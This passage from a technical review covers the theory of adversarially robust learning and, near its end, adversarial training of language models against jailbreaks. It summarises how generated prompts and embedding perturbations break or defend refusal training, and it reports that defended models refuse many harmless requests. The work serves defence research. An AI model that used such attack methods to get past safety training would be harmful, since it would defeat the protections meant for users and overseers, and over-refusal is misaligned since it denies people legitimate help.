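Here m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the input space. Liu and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 at about 26. Even if two balls per dimension were enough, m would be 2^26, or about 67 million, and γ would have to exceed about 1,800 for 50,000 images. With that budget, the adversary can replace almost the whole dataset with the single worst input, so the guarantee is vacuous for a dataset of this size. The experiments still show less robust overfitting, which the bound does not explain.

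### The standard accuracy given up

Bunzel compared the standard accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. About half of the matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The average losses, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset and adversary | Robust networks | All matches | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
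| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 per colour value | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Only two of the robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The robust networks fall especially far behind on CIFAR-100, where robustness has also improved more slowly. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench for that dataset is 42.66%, even with 50 million generated images.

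Changes to the algorithm have recovered little standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. The WideResNet-34-10 with 58.04% robust accuracy has a standard accuracy of 85.3%, lower than the 87.1% of the 2018 network. Adding images improves both robust and standard accuracy. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images has a standard accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 96.0% for an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel's method may understate the loss for such networks, because the ordinary ones were trained without the extra images.

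### Whether a better algorithm could be enough

In 2018, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43 points higher than robust accuracy. Four years of changes to the training algorithm raised the robust accuracy of the same architecture by about a third of that amount, and each gain was smaller than the last. Adding photographs or generated images to an already improved training method then raised robust accuracy by about nine points in one step. This supports the view that new losses and update rules alone will not close the gap.

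Recent gains are also close to the limits of measurement. On 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise, but a gain of 0.4 points from a single training run is still weak evidence of a better algorithm.

However, a slowdown among similar methods does not prove that no algorithm could do better. Before 2020, training runs produced and then discarded networks about eight points more robust than the fully trained ones, whose low accuracy could have been mistaken for evidence that 50,000 images were too few. According to the theories of memorisation, the problem also comes from an interaction between the network, the labels and the training procedure, which developers can change without collecting more data.

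Nearly all the methods in the table also output a single network trained on attacks against itself, so their results do not test voting over networks trained on subsamples, the method with the distribution-free guarantee. If a generator trained only on the 50,000 photographs counts as part of the algorithm, better algorithms and larger networks have already raised robust accuracy on RobustBench to 73.71%.

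## What the results imply for the design of defences

Developers usually report a defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 or a similar benchmark. The robust accuracy they can promise on other data depends on which known limits the defence removes.

| Change | Limit it can remove | Limits that remain |
|---|---|---|
| New loss or optimiser | Robust overfitting and poor optimisation | The minimum number of examples in the Gaussian model, the failure of proper learners, too small a network |
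| Built-in knowledge about the data | The Gaussian minimum | All of them, on data where the knowledge is wrong |
| More relevant data | The Gaussian minimum | The failure of proper learners, computational hardness, too small a network |
| Vote over models trained on subsamples | The failure of proper learners | The Gaussian minimum, computational hardness |

None of these changes helps when the adversary can turn inputs of different classes into the same input.

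The source of a defence's information matters, not which part of the program it changes. A new loss that makes the network imitate a teacher trained on other photographs brings in extra data, while a loss that adds no information can only make better use of the existing examples. Thresholding filters change the architecture, but they also add knowledge about the images that is right for MNIST and wrong for CIFAR-10.

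More data can cause a new problem if the network is small, because the law of robustness requires more parameters for more examples. Voting has the most general guarantee, but it requires the learner to know the perturbation set and minimise robust training error exactly. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a vote may act somewhat like a larger model, though they have not proved an equivalence.

A limit can hold in general and yet be irrelevant to a particular dataset. Taken literally, the Gaussian model implies that CIFAR-10 has more than enough images. The table is therefore a guide to what a defence cannot guarantee in general, and it does not predict benchmark scores.

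### A hypothetical claim

Suppose a team publishes a new loss function and reports 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using a WideResNet-34-10 trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The best earlier result under those conditions is 58.04%.

No theorem rules out a 12-point gain from a better loss function, since adding generated images has already taken networks past 70% robust accuracy with the same photographs. But the image generators added their own assumptions, and a loss function would need a comparable source of assumptions.

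A new loss might work by preventing robust overfitting. If so, its designers should compare it with older methods stopped at their best epoch, and can expect the gain to shrink as the training set grows, as it did for adversarial weight perturbation.

If the loss encodes something true about photographs, the team should be able to state that assumption and show that the loss's advantage disappears on data that violate it. If a teacher network supplies the training targets, the teacher's training images also count as data. The measurement could also be misleading, for instance if the network's answers are partly random.

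A claim that passed these checks would mean that the new loss uses 50,000 photographs better than earlier losses did. The same loss might still not produce a robust classifier for a hospital with 500 labelled scans, because 500 scans might be too few to train one with any loss.

### Allowing a small share of perturbations to succeed

A defence can also aim for less than full robustness. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count an input as an error only if more than a share ρ of randomly drawn perturbations fool the classifier, and not whenever a single one does:

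probabilistic robust error = P[ (share of x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ y) > ρ ]

In the earlier Gaussian example with a million coordinates and ε = 0.25, one training example is enough instead of 15 if the classifier only has to withstand 99% of random perturbations (ρ = 1%). The worst perturbation lowers the one-example classifier's average score of 1,000,000 by 3.16 million. A random one typically changes it by about 2,300, because its effects on different coordinates mostly cancel out, and only 1% of random perturbations lower it by more than about 5,300. The error at ρ = 1% is therefore barely above the standard error of 0.003% on unperturbed inputs.

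Robey and colleagues also prove that, for any small ρ₀, there is a class of classifiers that takes on the order of log(1/ρ₀) examples to learn with full robustness but only a constant number when ρ is at least ρ₀. Robey (2024), in the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which includes this work, describes probabilistic robustness as having the same sample complexity as ordinary learning. But the result covers only specially constructed classes, and the saving it establishes is modest, since log₂(1/ρ₀) is about 7 when ρ₀ is 1% and about 20 when it is one in a million.

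The relaxation does not help every class. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, proved that for every ρ below 1 there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn to this standard. In their construction, all classifiers err on a shared block of each perturbation set, and this block uses up exactly the allowance ρ. Tiny additional blocks then determine which inputs count as errors, much as single points do in the construction by Montasser and colleagues. The sharp cut-off at ρ causes this failure. If the loss instead rises gradually with the share of harmful perturbations, minimising it on the training set works for every class of finite VC dimension.

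Probabilistic robustness gives up protection against anyone who searches for a harmful perturbation. Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for it at ε = 8/255 and compared it with other networks:

| Training | Images on which at least 99% of random perturbations fail | Accuracy under a projected gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 82.32% | 47.07% |
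| Probabilistically robust | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Such a network may be a good choice against sensor noise, but it offers almost no security against a deliberate attack.

### Comparing the learner with a benchmark under a stronger attack

Researchers rarely have a precise reason for choosing one ε over a slightly larger one. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, therefore relax the benchmark. The learner faces perturbations of size ε, but its robust error only has to come close to the lowest robust error that any classifier in the class achieves at size (1 + γ)ε. With ε = 8/255 and γ = 1/4, the larger size is 10/255.

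Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, showed that a simple learner is enough if some member of the class is perfectly robust to perturbations of size (1 + γ)ε. The learner runs robust empirical risk minimisation once at that size, then labels each new input by a majority vote of the resulting classifier's outputs within γε of the input. The classifier may still err in regions near new inputs, but with enough training examples these regions are usually too small to change the vote. A step like this vote is necessary because proper learners can fail even with tolerance.

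Tolerance no longer reduces the number of examples that the best guarantees require. The best bound without it was exponential in v until Montasser improved it in 2026. Ignoring logarithmic factors in v, the tolerant guarantee requires on the order of v·d·log(1 + 1/γ)/α examples. For d = 3,072 and γ = 1/4, this is about 5,000 times the v/α that is enough for voting without tolerance. The tolerant learner still has the advantage of needing only one training run, but it must examine a whole neighbourhood for every prediction.

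The tolerant standard gives a weaker guarantee wherever the lowest possible error rises quickly with ε. In the earlier example of six points on a line, that error is 1/6 at ε = 1 and 1/3 at ε = 1.6. With γ = 0.6, a learner could fail on a third of the inputs at ε = 1 and still meet the tolerant standard.

Tolerance does not remove the Gaussian lower bound either. A classifier built from the true mean vector is almost perfectly robust at both perturbation sizes, so a tolerant learner must still reach a low robust error at ε, which takes as many examples as it does without tolerance.

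### Declining to answer

A defence can also let the classifier reject suspicious inputs. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls such a classifier a detector. A detector is robust on an input if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version.

Many researchers considered detecting adversarial examples easier than classifying them robustly. Tramèr proved that any detector robust at ε yields a classifier that is robust at ε/2, with no higher robust error. The classifier outputs the detector's label unless the detector rejects the input. In that case, it searches within ε/2 of the input for a point that the detector accepts, and outputs that point's label. The search succeeds because the original, unperturbed input lies within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any point the search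 finds is within ε of the original, where a robust detector never gives a wrong label.

This construction uses no additional training examples, so the Gaussian lower bound also applies to detectors, with ε/2 in place of ε. Since the bound scales with ε², allowing rejection lowers it by a factor of four. Lower bounds on computation do not carry over to detectors, because the search is infeasible for a large network.

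Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether claims are plausible. If the hypothetical network with 70% robust accuracy at 8/255 could reject pictures, the theorem would imply a classifier with 70% robust accuracy at 4/255. Rebuffi and colleagues had already reached about 79% at that perturbation size without outside data, so the claim would be plausible. A detector with 90% at 8/255 would imply a breakthrough in robust classification. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time, and later evaluations completely broke many of them.

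Rejection also has drawbacks for legitimate users, because a detector strict enough to avoid nearly all wrong answers may also reject many natural inputs. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness, whatever the rejection rule. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) is more favourable to abstention, giving a setting in which robust classification is hard without it and possible with it.

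Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, point out that most studies do not penalise a classifier for rejecting altered inputs. The classifier then has no reason to label a slightly altered picture that it could have got right. Chen and colleagues instead penalise each rejection, most heavily when the perturbation is smallest.

Abstention can provide guarantees without a perturbation set. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the adversary choose any test inputs. Its learner makes few errors on those inputs and rejects few inputs from the training distribution, but it may reject almost everything else. It also needs access to the unlabelled test inputs before classifying them. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that learning with arbitrary test inputs requires both abstention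 and access to the unlabelled test inputs in advance.

### Adversarial training of language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, must also handle arbitrary inputs. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts that get an answer anyway. In adversarial training, developers search for changes to a prompt that make a harmful answer more likely, then train the model to refuse the changed prompt.

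Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that adversarial training covers too little of the range of possible prompts. A model can withstand an optimised attack and still comply when someone merely rewords or translates the request. They attribute this to the variety of natural language and, citing the 2018 theorem, to the high sample complexity of robust learning.

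To supply more prompts, they used a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a harmful answer to prompts that might produce it. For each harmful behaviour in their training set, they generated 1,000 candidates and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect, which gave 1,600 prompts in total. They then ran adversarial training on these prompts by perturbing the numbers that represent the words inside the model. A penalty discouraged changes in the model's responses to ordinary requests.

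They tested the models on 100 harmful requests from a separate benchmark, using five attacks. One attack generates prompts with a diffusion model, and the other four work differently. The results for Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, were:

| Training | Success of the best of the four other attacks | Success of the diffusion attack | Requests broken by at least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
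|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Perturbations, fixed set of prompts | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT, an earlier method combining two kinds of attack | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbations | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Generated prompts and perturbations | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The last column covers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests with the new method, compared with 75% with MixAT.

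Generated prompts alone or perturbations alone left 88% of requests open to some attack, while the combination left 36%. Better coverage therefore helped a great deal but did not replace adversarial training. The relevance of the prompts mattered as well as their number. Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of the diffusion attack from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues used the 16 least effective candidates instead, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests, a higher rate than with a single effective prompt.

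These figures probably overstate the general gain in security. Almost all of the improvement over earlier adversarial training is against the diffusion attack, which generates its prompts by the same method used to create the training set. Against the other four attacks, the new method is no better than MixAT on Llama3-8B. The diffusion model was also trained on outside text, so unlike the main CIFAR-10 generators, it may have supplied new data as well as useful assumptions.

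The protection also made the models less helpful. Qwen2.5-14B answered 74.8% of the harmless requests before the new training and 46.4% afterwards. Refusal is a form of abstention, and it has the same drawback here as it does for images.

Hu and colleagues support their method with a bound on how much the average adversarial loss over generated prompts can differ from the average over real ones. If the loss lies between −M and M, the difference is at most 2Mτ, where τ measures how much the two distributions of prompts differ for a given harmful answer, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The experiments do not measure τ. Because two such averages can never differ by more than 2M, the bound is informative only if τ is well below 1. It also applies to the full distribution of generated prompts and does not determine how many prompts are enough.

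### Which assumptions fail for language models

The theorems about robust classification assume a fixed perturbation set, but nobody can list every wording of a harmful request. Hu and colleagues put no effective limit on the size of the perturbations during training and stop the search after a set number of steps. Hanneke and Shaeiri's guarantee allows perturbation sets of any shape, so it could in principle cover all rewordings of a request. But their learner would have to find a model that withstands every rewording of as many requests as possible, and no practical search can check every rewording.

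In these theorems, each picture also has a single correct label, whereas a prompt has many acceptable answers. Hu and colleagues require only that the answer not be harmful. They count an answer as harmful if an automated judge scores it above 0.5, so the judge's mistakes affect the measured robustness. A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score, so robustness has to be reported together with helpfulness.

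The theorems also assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Attackers can change their prompts once they know how a model behaves, so a training set that covers current prompts may not cover later ones. The 2018 lower bound is therefore only an analogy for language models, and does not prove that they need more training prompts.

A defence can improve robustness without adding training data. SmoothLLM, which is included in Robey's thesis, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses to them. In its experiments, one extra query per prompt gave some robustness. Random alterations may work less well against attacks that use ordinary language, because a reworded request can keep its meaning when a few characters change.
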